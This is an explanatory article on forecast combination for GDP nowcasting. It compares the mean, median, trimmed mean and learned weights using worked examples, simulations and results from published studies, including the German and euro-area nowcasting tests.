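Since the inequality holds in every quarter, the mean nowcast's MAE over any set of quarters is never higher than the average of the models' MAEs. This requires no assumption about the economy or the quality of the models. Manski (2010), in *When consensus choice dominates individualism*, derives the result from Jensen's inequality, which also covers squared error and every other convex loss.

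Combining reduces squared error in more cases than it reduces absolute error. The mean nowcast's squared error equals the models' average squared error minus the variance of their nowcasts, so it is below that average whenever the models disagree, even if they are all on the same side of the outcome. With growth of 0.1%, the models' average squared error is 0.51 and the mean nowcast's is 0.25, but the mean nowcast's absolute error is the same as the models' average. A study that reports only the MSE can therefore make combining look more useful than it is to someone who cares about the MAE.

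In practice, the gain in absolute error can be small. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, analysed 15,455 sets of forecasts for 20 US indicators from the same survey. On average, a forecaster picked at random missed by about 22% of the actual value, while the mean and the median of the forecasts each missed by about 20%.

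### The median is at least as accurate as most of the models

The median has a different guarantee. When the number of models is odd, more than half of them, counting the median model itself, have an absolute error at least as large as the median's. If the official figure is above the median nowcast, these include the median model and every model below it. If the official figure is below the median nowcast, they include the median model and every model above it. If the two are equal, the median nowcast has no error.

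So with five models, the median is at least as accurate as three of them in every quarter, counting the model that supplies the median. With an even number, such as the Portuguese lab's twelve nowcasts, the median is at least as accurate as half of them.

The mean has no such guarantee. When growth is 0.3% in the example above, the mean nowcast misses by 0.3 points and four of the five models do better. In Siqueira Neto and Fontanari's data, the mean was more accurate than most forecasters only 67% of the time.

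But the median can have a larger error than the average model. If five nowcasts are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 and the official figure is 1, the median is 0 and misses by 1. Three models also miss by 1 and two are exactly right, so the models' average error is 0.6. The guarantee still holds, because the median is as accurate as the three models at 0, but it is of little use when most models are wrong. Manski notes that the result for the median does not settle whether the median improves on the average outcome.

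With five models, the median's absolute error can be at most 5/3 times the average model's, which is the ratio in this example. This is because at least three of the five models have absolute errors no smaller than the median's, so the average model's error is at least three fifths of the median's. For larger odd numbers of models, the limit rises towards 2 but never reaches it. The same limit applies to the MAE over a whole test, but it is a weak guarantee because it allows the median to do much worse than the average model.

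### Neither guarantee is about a particular model

A combined nowcast can have a lower MAE than the average model but a higher one than the best model. If one model is always 0.1 points too high and four are always 0.5 points too high, the mean nowcast's MAE is 0.42 and the median's is 0.50, while the first model's is 0.10.

The median's guarantee applies to each quarter separately, not to the test as a whole, because the majority of models it covers can change from quarter to quarter. In this invented example, the official figure is 1 in all five quarters, and a different group of three models is wrong each time.

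| Quarter | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| MAE | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

In this example, the median is at least as accurate as three of the five models every quarter, yet it is less accurate than all five over the whole test. Real models are unlikely to outperform the median in such a regular rotation, but arithmetic alone can't show whether the median is more accurate than any one model, so that has to be tested on data.

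The survey evidence fits this. McNees (1992), in *The uses and abuses of ‘consensus’ forecasts*, calls it tautological that consensus forecasts beat most individual forecasters. He also confirms that, for any given variable, roughly a third of forecasters were more accurate than the consensus. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari report that, in a single round of forecasts, the mean beat every participant only 1.5% of the time and the median 2.6%.

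### An illustrative pool of five models

The two inequalities limit what combining can do, but the size of the gain depends on how much of the error is common to all the models. In a hypothetical example, five equally accurate models have normally distributed errors centred on zero. The common error has a standard deviation of 0.40 points and each model-specific error has a standard deviation of 0.25 points, all independent of each other.

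The variances of independent errors add, so a single model's error has a variance of 0.40² + 0.25² = 0.2225. Averaging five models leaves the variance of their common error unchanged and divides the variance of the model-specific error by five. For normal errors centred on zero, the mean absolute error (MAE) is √(2/π), or about 0.798, times the standard deviation.

| | Common variance | Specific variance | Standard deviation | MAE |
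|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.16 | 0.0625 | 0.472 | 0.376 |
| Mean of five | 0.16 | 0.0125 | 0.415 | 0.331 |
| Common error alone | 0.16 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.319 |

Using the mean of five models instead of one lowers the MAE by 0.045 points, or 12%. Adding more models of the same kind could never bring it below 0.319. (The median's MAE is slightly higher than the mean's here, at about 0.337.)

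In about half of all quarters, the error the five models share is large enough relative to their individual errors that they all miss in the same direction. The absolute error of the mean nowcast then equals the average of the five models' absolute errors. The whole reduction comes from the other quarters, when some models are too high and others too low. In those quarters, the reduction averages about 0.09 points.

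The correlation between two models' errors in this example is 0.16 / 0.2225 = 0.72. Diebold and colleagues give a formula for the effect of averaging k forecasts when all errors have variance σ² and correlation ρ:

MSE(k) = (σ² / k) · [1 + (k − 1) · ρ]

With σ² = 0.2225, ρ = 0.72 and k = 5, the formula gives 0.1725, the same as adding the variances in the table. They also prove that the formula describes the typical group of k forecasters even when some are more accurate and some pairs more alike than others, as long as σ² is the average variance and ρ is the average covariance divided by σ². This result applies to the mean and to squared errors. The median also depends on which models err together, as in the case of the changing majorities.

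With their estimate of 0.80 for US growth, averaging five forecasts cuts the MSE by 16%. If the errors are normal, the MAE falls by only about 8%. For inflation, where forecasters have less error in common, the MSE falls by 34% and the MAE by about 19%. The illustrative pool is thus somewhat more favourable to combining than the survey's growth forecasts.

### When the economy shifts

The discussion so far has assumed that each model's accuracy stays constant over time. Hendry and Clements (2002), in *Pooling of Forecasts*, argue that much of the success of combining comes from changes in accuracy. A forecaster who knew the correct equation for a stable economy would have no reason to average its forecast with others. Real models are all wrong in different ways, and sudden shifts in the economy make different models less accurate at different times.

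Suppose growth depends on industry and services, and each of two models includes only one of them. Averaging their nowcasts can help because the average contains only half of each model's omission, although in a stable economy a single regression with both variables would be better. If the two omitted parts are unrelated and add a² and b² to the models' mean squared errors, they add (a² + b²) / 4 to the mean squared error of the average. This is always less than the larger of a² and b², and it is less than the smaller if the smaller is more than a third of the larger.

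If services jump while industry stays flat, the industry model misses the jump and its forecast is too low. The services model's forecast may be too high. Industry and services normally rise together, so the model's coefficient on services also includes the usual rise in industry, which isn't happening this time. In that case the two errors largely cancel.

Hendry and Clements simulated cases like this with 50,000 repetitions. The table shows the mean squared errors when each model had 20 past observations and the shift was one standard deviation of the variable that moved.

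| Case | Model with the shifting variable | Model with the other variable | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift, correlation 0.75 | 1.20 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Shift, correlation 0.75 | 2.52 | 1.64 | 0.31 |
| Shift, correlation −0.75 | 2.54 | 1.64 | 1.94 |

When the models' indicators were positively correlated, the shift more than doubled both models' errors but hardly affected the error of their average. When the correlation was negative, both models erred in the same direction, so the average had a larger error than the better model. The positive case seems more relevant to GDP, since most indicators of activity rise and fall together.

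The next shift may come from industry instead, and the industry model would then become the less accurate of the two. A forecaster who always uses the model with the best recent record could switch to the industry model just before it fails. Averaging the two models protects against this, and Hendry and Clements describe it as a form of insurance.

Their results are for squared errors, and the argument is weaker for the MAE. Suppose that industry and services are unrelated, and that a jump in services makes the industry model 0.6 points too low while the services model is exactly right. The average is then 0.3 points too low. Later, a jump in industry makes the services model 0.6 points too low while the industry model is exactly right, and the average is again 0.3 points too low. Over the two episodes, each model has an MAE of 0.3, and so does the average. The average has half the MSE of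 either model, but its MAE is no lower because the two models' errors never had opposite signs.

The error of a median of more than two models also depends on how many of them omit the variable that shifts. Four of the six models in the Portuguese test leave out exports and imports. If a surge in exports made those four forecasts too low by similar amounts, the median of the six would also be too low, even if the two models with trade data were right.

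Hendry and Clements also re-examined an example from Bates and Granger's 1969 article, which started much of the research on combining forecasts. The data are the output of Britain's gas, electricity and water industries from 1950 to 1965, with one forecast from a straight-line trend and another from an exponential trend. The yearly errors they list give an MAE of 2.9 index points for the straight line, 1.9 for the exponential trend and 2.1 for a simple average of the two forecasts. The combined forecast had a smaller error than the two models' average MAE of 2.4, but a larger one than the exponential trend. All of the improvement over 2.4 came from the five years in which one forecast was too low and the other too high.

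Giving the straight line a weight of 0.16, chosen with knowledge of all the errors, reduced the sum of squared errors from 84.4 for the exponential trend alone to 78.8. But when Hendry and Clements first corrected each forecast for its average past error, the exponential trend alone had a sum of 77.0, and giving any weight to the straight line increased it. Combining had mainly offset two opposite biases that a forecaster could have corrected directly. The Portuguese lab already adds each model's last error to half of its nowcasts, which may leave less bias for the median to offset.

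Combining models does not help when the relationship between GDP and the indicators shifts, because all the models then tend to fail in the same direction. Some may keep failing for many quarters.

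## When should the median beat the mean?

When the models do not all fail together, the forecaster still has to choose between their mean and their median. A forecaster scored on absolute error should report the median of their probability distribution for the outcome. That can differ from the median of the models' forecasts, so scoring on absolute error is not enough reason to choose the latter.

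### Two different medians

Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance that GDP will grow by 0.4% and a 40% chance that it will fall by 0.6%. The mean of this distribution is 0.0% and the median is 0.4%.

| Number reported | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, 0.0 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Median, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Gneiting's *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) gives the general rule that the mean of the distribution minimizes expected squared error and the median minimizes expected absolute error. Raising a forecast slightly reduces the absolute error if the outcome is above the forecast and increases it by the same amount if the outcome is below. Expected absolute error is therefore lowest where the two cases are equally likely, which is at the median.

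The nowcasts from five models are five estimates of growth, not a distribution of this kind. Models that use the same data can agree closely and all be a full percentage point off. Knüppel and Krüger (2019), in *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool*, show that under some realistic conditions disagreement among forecasts carries no information about how large the errors will be.

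The median minimizes the sum of absolute distances to the models' nowcasts, but it can be further than the mean from actual GDP growth. For the nowcasts 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.6, the distances add up to 1.6 from the median (0.4) and 2.0 from the mean (0.6). If growth turns out to be 0.7%, the mean is closer.

A forecaster who wants the median of the distribution for GDP should change the regressions, for example by fitting them to minimize absolute instead of squared errors. How best to combine the resulting forecasts depends instead on how the models' errors are distributed around the truth.

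### Independent errors

Leave the common error aside for now, and suppose that n models have independent specific errors with the same symmetric distribution around zero and variance σ². The variance of their mean is σ²/n. For a large number of models, the variance of their median is approximately

1 / (4 · n · f(0)²)

where f(0) is the height of the error distribution's density at zero. The median depends on how tightly the models crowd around the centre. How far out the remaining models lie doesn't matter to it, but it matters a great deal to the mean.

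For normal errors, f(0) is 1/(σ√(2π)), so the median's variance is (π/2) · σ²/n, about 1.57 times the mean's. The median of 100 models is therefore about as accurate as the mean of 64. *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* (2024) describes this as the median wasting about 36% of its data.

The loss is smaller in small pools. Park, Kim and Wang (2019) simulated ten million normal samples of each size up to 100 in *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators*. Their efficiency figures imply the following ratios.

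| Number of models | Median's variance relative to the mean's |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.43 |
| 6 | 1.29 |
| 12 | 1.41 |
| Very many | 1.57 |

Six models do better than five because the median of an even number of forecasts averages the two middle values, which makes it a little more like a mean.

The Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails, reverses the ranking. Its density is e^(−|u|/b) / (2b), so its variance is 2b² and its height at zero is 1/(2b). The mean's variance is 2b²/n, and with many models the median's is about half that, b²/n. With five models, the mean's variance is 0.40b² and the median's is 0.35b², only 12% lower.

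### A simulation with occasional outliers

A model that works normally in most quarters but occasionally produces an absurd forecast is a more natural worry than Laplace-distributed errors, which few forecasters would expect. Chan, Stock and Watson (1999) simulated such occasional failures in *A dynamic factor model framework for forecast combination*.

Chan and colleagues simulated an outcome that is the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable shock with a variance of 1. Each forecast is the predictable part, multiplied by a number close to 1 that differs between forecasters, plus its own noise. The noise usually has a variance of 1, but with a small probability it comes from a distribution with a variance of 25, which is five times as wide. These outliers occur independently in each forecast. They set the probability at 0, 2% or 5% and repeated each experiment 10,000 times.

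They compared the mean and the median with four methods that estimate weights from past data. One regresses the outcome on the forecasts by ordinary least squares. Two others, James–Stein and ridge regression, pull the least squares weights towards equality. The fourth predicts the outcome from the forecasts' first principal component, which captures their main common movement.

The table shows the mean squared error of the mean and the median. A forecaster who knew the predictable part exactly would score 1.

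| Forecasts combined | Mean, no outliers | Median, no outliers | Mean, 2% | Median, 2% | Mean, 5% | Median, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.207 | 1.294 | 1.300 | 1.308 | 1.442 | 1.326 |
| 10 | 1.102 | 1.142 | 1.153 | 1.150 | 1.231 | 1.162 |
| 20 | 1.052 | 1.074 | 1.074 | 1.078 | 1.110 | 1.082 |
| 30 | 1.035 | 1.053 | 1.047 | 1.051 | 1.074 | 1.055 |

Without outliers, the mean is better than the median in every row. With 2% outliers the two are almost equal, and with 5% the median is clearly better. With 5% outliers and at least five forecasts, the median also beats all four methods that estimate weights. Least squares does badly with large pools. With 20 forecasts and no outliers, its error is 1.316 because it has to estimate 20 weights from 100 observations.

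In some of the trials without outliers, Chan and colleagues let each forecaster's multiplier drift over time, so that some forecasts came to overreact to the predictable part and others to underreact. In the most extreme version with five forecasts, the mean's error was 2.042 and the median's was 2.499. Subtracting the unavoidable error of 1 leaves 1.042 and 1.499, a ratio of 1.44, which is almost exactly what normal errors would give.

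Within any one period, which is where the median is taken, the scatter across forecasters was normal, even though each forecaster's errors over time were far from normal. All the forecasts scattered widely when the predictable part was large and stayed close together when it was small, so every forecaster's record had many small misses and a few enormous ones. A few huge misses in a model's record are therefore not enough reason to prefer the median. It matters whether the other models were close to the truth in those same quarters.

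### How many outliers does it take?

The large-sample formula gives the point at which the median overtakes the mean. Let p be the probability of an outlier and σ² the variance of a normal-quality error. The average variance of a forecast's noise is (1 − p) · σ² + p · 25σ², so

variance of the mean = (1 + 24p) · σ² / n

An outlier distribution that is five times as wide is only a fifth as high at zero. The density at zero is therefore 1 − p + p/5 = 1 − 0.8p times its usual height, and

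variance of the median ≈ (π/2) · σ² / [n · (1 − 0.8p)²]

The two are equal when

(1 + 24p) · (1 − 0.8p)² = π/2

which gives p ≈ 0.027. With many models, outliers in about 2.7% of the forecasts are enough for the median to win.

The simulation results closely match the formulas. For 20 forecasts with 2% outliers, the formulas put the avoidable part of the error at 0.074 for the mean and 0.081 for the median, and the simulated values are 0.074 and 0.078. With 5% outliers, the formulas give 0.110 and 0.085, and the simulated values are 0.110 and 0.082. The median is already ahead at 2% in only one row, the one for ten forecasts, and by only 0.003. That is plausible because the median loses less efficiency in a small, even-numbered pool, so it overtakes the mean at a lower share of outliers.

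For five models, a similar calculation gives a crossover of about 2.1%. If each model has a 2.1% chance of going wrong in a quarter, at least one of the five goes wrong in about one in ten quarters.

These thresholds apply only to outliers that are five times as wide as normal errors. The large-sample crossover rises to about 10% if the outliers are three times as wide and falls to about 0.6% if they are ten times as wide. A forecaster who knows only that the models "sometimes go wrong" can't tell whether the pool is above or below the crossover.

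### A large common error makes the choice matter less

The variances above leave out the error that all models share. In the earlier pool of five, this common error had a standard deviation of 0.40 points, and each model's specific error had a standard deviation of 0.25 points. The specific part of the median's error has a variance 43% higher than the mean's. Once the common error is added, the median's mean squared error is only 3% higher, and its MAE is about 0.337 points, compared with 0.331 for the mean.

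The median's advantage shrinks in the same way. If each model in this pool has a 5% chance of an outlier five times as wide, the MAE is about 0.345 for the mean and 0.339 for the median. The choice between them changes the MAE by about 0.005 points in either direction, less than the rounding in an official growth figure. A gap this small would take a very long test to detect. This fits with the Philadelphia Fed's *Battle of the Forecasts* (2021), which found mostly insignificant differences between the mean and the median in its survey.

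Heavy tails in a record of forecast errors often come from quarters in which GDP moved unexpectedly and every model missed. All the models share that error, so it is not a reason to prefer the median to the mean.

Some of the common error comes from using any kind of average to combine forecasts. Satopää points out in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* that means, trimmed means and medians all stay between the lowest and highest forecasts, which is inefficient when forecasters have different information. Suppose growth is normally 0.5%. One model picks up good news from industry worth 0.2 points, and another picks up separate good news from services, also worth 0.2 points. Both nowcasts are 0.7%, so their mean and median are too, but the two pieces of news together imply growth of 0.9%. Only a model with both indicators, or a rule that adds up the news, would produce that nowcast.

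### Skewed errors

So far the specific errors have been symmetric, so the mean and the median estimate the same value. When the errors are skewed, the two estimate different values, and either can be the wrong one.

Suppose five models have independent errors and no common error. Each has a small error 80% of the time and is much too high the other 20%. The second row of the table adds 0.1 to every error and is otherwise the same as the first.

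| Error in 80% of quarters | Error in 20% of quarters | MAE of the mean | MAE of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | +0.4 | 0.066 | 0.117 |
| 0.0 | +0.5 | 0.100 | 0.029 |

When the models are usually a little too low and sometimes much too high, their errors average zero. The large misses offset the small ones in the mean, but the median discards them. When the models are usually right, the large misses only add error, and the median removes most of it. With more models, the mean's error approaches zero in the first row while the median's approaches 0.1, and the opposite happens in the second row.

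Bridge equations seem more likely to resemble the first row. Ordinary least squares with a constant makes each equation's errors average zero over the quarters used to fit it, so an equation that is occasionally much too high must be too low at other times. A fault that appears after fitting, such as a change in how a survey is conducted, is closer to the second row, because the equation was right before and the new error doesn't offset any earlier ones.

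The common error reduces the effect here too. If the common error is normal with a standard deviation of 0.40, a persistent bias of 0.1 raises the MAE of a very large pool from 0.319 to 0.329.

### Models that are wrong together

The usual measure of the median's robustness is how many wild values it can withstand. Park and colleagues put this number at two out of five, two out of six and five out of twelve. These counts are reassuring if models go wrong separately, but much less so if several are versions of the same equation.

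Suppose three of the five models in the running example are copies of each other. The median is then always the copies' nowcast, whatever the other two models produce, so it has the error of a single model. The mean gives the copies a combined weight of three fifths, which is too much, but it still uses the other two models.

| Pool | MAE of the mean | MAE of the median |
|---|---|---|
| Five different models | 0.331 | 0.337 |
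| Three copies and two other models | 0.345 | 0.376 |
| The same pool with the extra copies removed | 0.339 | 0.346 |

The median's disadvantage in the middle row, 0.031 points, is about five times its advantage in the pool with 5% outliers. Real models are rarely exact copies, so this is an upper limit. But it suggests that duplicated equations are a bigger danger to a median nowcast than occasional outliers are to a mean.

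The median's advantage depends on how many of the models are copies of each other. If only two of the five are copies and both are badly wrong, the median is still one of the other three nowcasts, while the mean moves by two fifths of the copies' error.

Three of the six equations in the Portuguese lab's test use the Economic Climate Indicator. If a misleading survey pushed their nowcasts far above the other three, the median would be the midpoint between the lowest of the high group and the highest of the low group. Any further push would then raise the median by half as much, just as it would the mean. Taking the median of all twelve nowcasts doesn't help, because it can withstand only five extreme values and each equation appears twice, so the same survey would affect six.

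A forecaster can guard against this by first averaging the equations that use similar data and then taking the median of the group averages. A forecaster can also drop models before combining. *Another look at forecast trimming for combinations* (2022) proposes an algorithm that selects forecasts by considering their robustness, accuracy and diversity together. The algorithm generally performed better than the alternatives tested, although the paper argues that forecasters do not always need to consider diversity.

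### The trimmed mean as a compromise

A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the lowest and highest nowcasts and averages the rest. In a pool of five, trimming 20% from each end removes the lowest and the highest nowcast. For 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.6, the trimmed mean is (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.4, which here equals the median.

With five normal errors, this trimmed mean has about 1.13 times the variance of the mean, and the median has about 1.43 times. The trimmed mean therefore loses much less accuracy than the median when there are no outliers. The approximate MAEs in the running example are as follows.

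| | No outliers | 5% outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.331 | 0.345 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.333 | 0.336 |
| Median | 0.337 | 0.339 |

The trimmed mean does best with 5% outliers because they usually occur one at a time. Trimming removes the outlier and still leaves three nowcasts to average. If two models are wildly wrong in the same direction, trimming removes only one of their nowcasts, so the median is safer.

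Chan and colleagues also tested trimming on real data. They forecast 215 monthly US economic series with 49 methods, each using only the series' own past. Some of the nonlinear methods, such as neural networks, occasionally gave extremely bad forecasts. The researchers ran the test once with these forecasts left in and once with any forecast change capped at the largest change in the series' history. The table gives the mean squared error of the one-month-ahead forecasts, relative to a simple autoregression.

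| | Forecasts capped | Forecasts not capped |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.946 | 2 or more |
| 5% trimmed from each end | 0.948 | 1.551 |
| 10% trimmed from each end | 0.950 | 0.987 |
| 20% trimmed from each end | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| 30% trimmed from each end | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| Median | 0.959 | 0.959 |

Once the forecasts were capped, every step from the mean towards the median made the result slightly worse. Without the cap, trimming 5% from each end was not enough, because it removed only about two of the 49 forecasts at each end. Chan and colleagues recommend trimming 10% or 20%. Their results suggest that a forecaster who checks each model's output for absurd values, and corrects them, can safely use the mean. A forecaster who runs the models unattended has more reason to trim.

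A winsorized mean is similar, but it replaces the extreme nowcasts with the nearest remaining ones instead of dropping them, so the five nowcasts become 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. In *Forecast combinations*, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) find little consensus in the literature on whether the mean or the median is better. They cite a 2008 study by Jose and Winkler in which trimmed and winsorized means looked attractive, particularly when the forecasts varied a lot.

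Trimming can also remove useful information. Francis Galton analysed 787 guesses of an ox's weight from a 1906 country fair and favoured the median, which was 1,207 pounds. According to *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (2014), the mean was 1,197 pounds, exactly the ox's weight, and trimming more guesses moved the estimate steadily away from it. The extreme guesses evidently helped here, though a single contest is weak evidence.

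### Weights designed for heavy-tailed errors

The median and the trimmed mean treat every model alike, whatever its record. Some later methods learn weights from past errors while limiting the influence of any single large miss. Cheng, Wang and Yang (2018), in *Forecast Combination Under Heavy-Tailed Errors*, developed two of these from an existing method called AFTER, which sets

weight of model i ∝ product over past periods of h(eᵢ / sᵢ) / sᵢ

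Here eᵢ is the model's error in a period, sᵢ is an estimate of that error's typical size, and h is an assumed error distribution. A model gains weight when its errors are likely under that distribution.

The choice of h matters most after a shock. Suppose GDP falls unexpectedly and two models with equal weights and the same s miss by 4s and 5s. If h is normal, the first model's weight becomes about 90 times the second's, although both missed badly and by similar amounts. If h is a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails, the ratio is only about 2. t-AFTER uses t-distributions, and g-AFTER mixes them with normal and Laplace distributions for when the forecaster doesn't know how heavy the tails are.

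Cheng and colleagues tested these methods on pools of five autoregressions with one to five lags. The table covers shocks with a variance of 1 and shows each method's squared distance from the predictable part of the outcome, relative to that of a version of AFTER that assumes Laplace errors.

| | Normal shocks | Heavy-tailed shocks (t, three degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.89 | 2.05 |
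| Median | 1.68 | 1.69 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.81 | 1.63 |
| g-AFTER | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In this simulation, the median beat the mean by more with normal shocks than with heavy-tailed ones, so heavy tails can't be the main reason for its lead. The shocks affect the outcome and are common to all five models. More likely, some of the autoregressions had too few lags and repeatedly gave poor forecasts, which pulled the mean away from the better models. A method that learns from past errors can give such models almost no weight, while the mean gives them the same weight as the others.

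The gains were also large on 1,428 series from the M3 forecasting competition, where g-AFTER's squared error averaged about 30% less than the mean's. In the most extreme cases, some forecasters were consistently far worse than the rest. A lab that has already selected its bridge equations for fit is unlikely to have any that bad in its pool, and a quarterly nowcast provides only four new errors a year for learning the weights.

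## Does a combination beat the best single model, in calm times and in crises?

A forecaster could use the best model in a pool and ignore the rest, instead of learning weights for all of them. Whether this beats combining depends on which single model is meant. The typical model ranks in the middle of the pool for accuracy. The chosen model is the one a forecaster would have picked at the time, using only past data. The best model in hindsight had the lowest error over the whole test.

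The best model in hindsight needs only a moderate advantage over a typical model to beat the mean. When errors are as highly correlated as in the survey of US growth forecasts, averaging five models gives an RMSE only about 8% below that of a typical model, so any single model that improves on the typical RMSE by more than that beats the mean. With the less correlated errors of the inflation forecasts, the required improvement is about 19%. In a pool of several hundred models, a few will usually achieve this, if only by luck, but it is much harder to identify one of them beforehand.

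### Choosing among 390 models of German GDP

Kuzin, Marcellino and Schumacher (2009), in *Pooling versus model selection for nowcasting with many predictors*, tested combinations against all three kinds of single model. Using German GDP growth and 111 monthly indicators from 1992 onwards, they nowcast each quarter from 2000 to 2007 in pseudo real time, at the start of each of its three months. They put each indicator into two MIDAS regressions, one with past GDP growth and one without, which made 222 single-indicator models. They added 168 factor models, which differed in the number of factors and the estimation method.

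The table gives each method's mean squared error relative to that of a naive nowcast, the average of past GDP growth. A value below 1 means the method beat the naive nowcast. "Best" means the lowest average over the three months.

| | Third month | Second month | First month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single-indicator model in hindsight | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Best factor model in hindsight | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
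| Single-indicator model chosen by BIC | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.50 |
| Single-indicator model chosen by recent errors | 0.86 | 1.26 | 0.99 |
| Mean of single-indicator models | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Median of single-indicator models | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Mean of all models | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Median of all models | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The best single-indicator model used a survey of business expectations in wholesale trade. It beat every combination in the table in all three months, but only slightly beat the mean of all models in the third month, when its RMSE was 15% lower than that of the naive nowcast, compared with 13% lower for the mean.

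A forecaster in 2000 had no way of knowing that wholesale expectations would do so well. One standard way to choose is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC),

BIC = T · ln(s²) + k · ln(T)

where T is the number of quarters, s² is the variance of the model's residuals and k is its number of coefficients. The forecaster picks the model with the lowest value. With 60 quarters, an extra coefficient has to reduce the residual variance by about 7% to be worth including. The single-indicator models all had two or three coefficients by Kuzin and colleagues' count, so the criterion mostly picked whichever had fitted the past best. In the first month of the quarter, the result had a mean squared error 50% above the naive nowcast's.

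Choosing the model with the lowest error over the previous four quarters worked a little better, but it was still less accurate than the naive nowcast in the second month. Four quarters are very few for judging 222 models. If all the models were equally accurate, with independent normal errors, the best-scoring one would typically show, by luck, a mean squared error about a twentieth of its true value. Real models' errors are correlated, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

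Kuzin and colleagues report that selection succeeded in one case, when they chose a factor model by its recent errors. However, they print the same six figures for this method and for the median of the factor models. One of the two rows is probably a copying error, so neither is safe to rely on. All four versions of the factor models chosen by information criteria did worse than the naive nowcast in the third month.

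The combinations easily beat the typical single model. The mean of all models was more accurate than at least 96% of the single-indicator models and 88% of the factor models in every month of the quarter. The mean of the single-indicator models beat 84–87% of those models, and their median beat 77–79%.

One plausible reason the median did worse with single-indicator models is that most of the indicators contain little information about GDP. Only 20 of the 222 models beat the naive nowcast in all three months. If most indicators are uninformative, most nowcasts will be close to average growth, and so will their median. Suppose that 180 of 200 models give 0.3% and the other 20, which use informative indicators, give −0.7%. The informative models pull the mean down to 0.2% but leave the median at 0.3%.

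The near tie between the mean and the median of all models is weaker evidence than it looks. Kuzin and colleagues first combined the models within each class, to stop the larger class from dominating, and then combined the two results. The median of two numbers is their mean, so the second step was the same for both methods.

For 2004–2007 alone, the single-indicator models ranked differently, which shows that a model's good record may not last. Combining models was still better than selecting one. Adding industrial production to every single-indicator model left the combination of all models about as accurate as before.

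Marcellino and the same co-authors extended the work to six large industrialized countries in *Pooling versus model selection for nowcasting GDP with many predictors* (2013). The accuracy of single models again varied considerably over time, while that of combinations was very stable. Model selection did better than it had for Germany. Information criteria could beat the benchmarks, but the results depended heavily on the selection method. A forecaster who wants a single model therefore also risks choosing the wrong selection method.

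### Before, during and after the 2008 recession

The German test ended just before the financial crisis, but *Model Pooling and Changes in the Informational Content of Predictors* (Schwarzmüller, 2015) covers 2003 to 2013. It uses 39 bridge equations for euro-area GDP, each with one monthly indicator. Schwarzmüller averaged the months already published instead of projecting the missing ones, and re-estimated each equation at each date. This way, bad projections of an indicator could not cause a change in its equation's accuracy.

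The table shows mean squared errors relative to an autoregression with one lag, for nowcasts made on the 20th of the quarter's third month. The first row gives the relative error of the middle equation in each period, and the second gives the relative error that the best tenth of equations matched or beat.

| | 2003–2007 | 2008–2009 | 2010–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle equation | 1.07 | 0.84 | 1.02 |
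| Best tenth of equations | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Mean | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Median | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| BIC weights | 1.05 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Cross-validation weights | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

The mean and the median both beat the middle equation in all three periods. In the recession they fell far behind the best tenth of equations, but the equations in that tenth changed from period to period. Industrial production of consumer non-durables worked well before the recession and hardly beat the benchmark during it. The OECD's composite leading indicator did the opposite. The stock index was useful in the first two periods but not in the third. Depending on the date within the quarter, only 5–15% of the equations beat the benchmark in all three periods.

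These ratios can obscure how inaccurate the recession nowcasts were, because the benchmark also became much less accurate. Its mean squared error rose from 0.05 in the first period to 1.68 in the recession, then fell to 0.10. The mean nowcast's RMSE was therefore about 0.2 points before the recession, 1.1 points during it and 0.25 points afterwards. Combining improved on the benchmark by more in the recession than before it, but the mean nowcast's errors were about five times as large.

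The recession also widened the gap between the mean and the median. In the last nowcasts before the GDP release, the mean's relative error was 0.60 and the median's was 0.75, while the best tenth of equations reached 0.18. One would expect this pattern if only a minority of indicators, such as manufacturing output, captured the collapse.

BIC weights try to favour that minority. Each model's weight is proportional to

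exp(−½ · (its BIC − the lowest BIC in the pool))

so a model whose BIC is 6 above the lowest gets only a twentieth of the best model's weight. In practice, this comes close to choosing a few models. In the recession, it worked extremely well in the last nowcasts before each GDP release, with a relative error of 0.13. In 2010–2013, the same weights at the same point gave 1.04, worse than the benchmark. The plain mean had a relative error of 0.64 there.

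Cross-validation weights did much better. For each quarter t, Schwarzmüller re-estimated model m without that quarter and recorded its error, ẽₘ(t). The weights wₘ are the non-negative numbers, adding up to one, that minimize

Σₜ (Σₘ wₘ · ẽₘ(t))²

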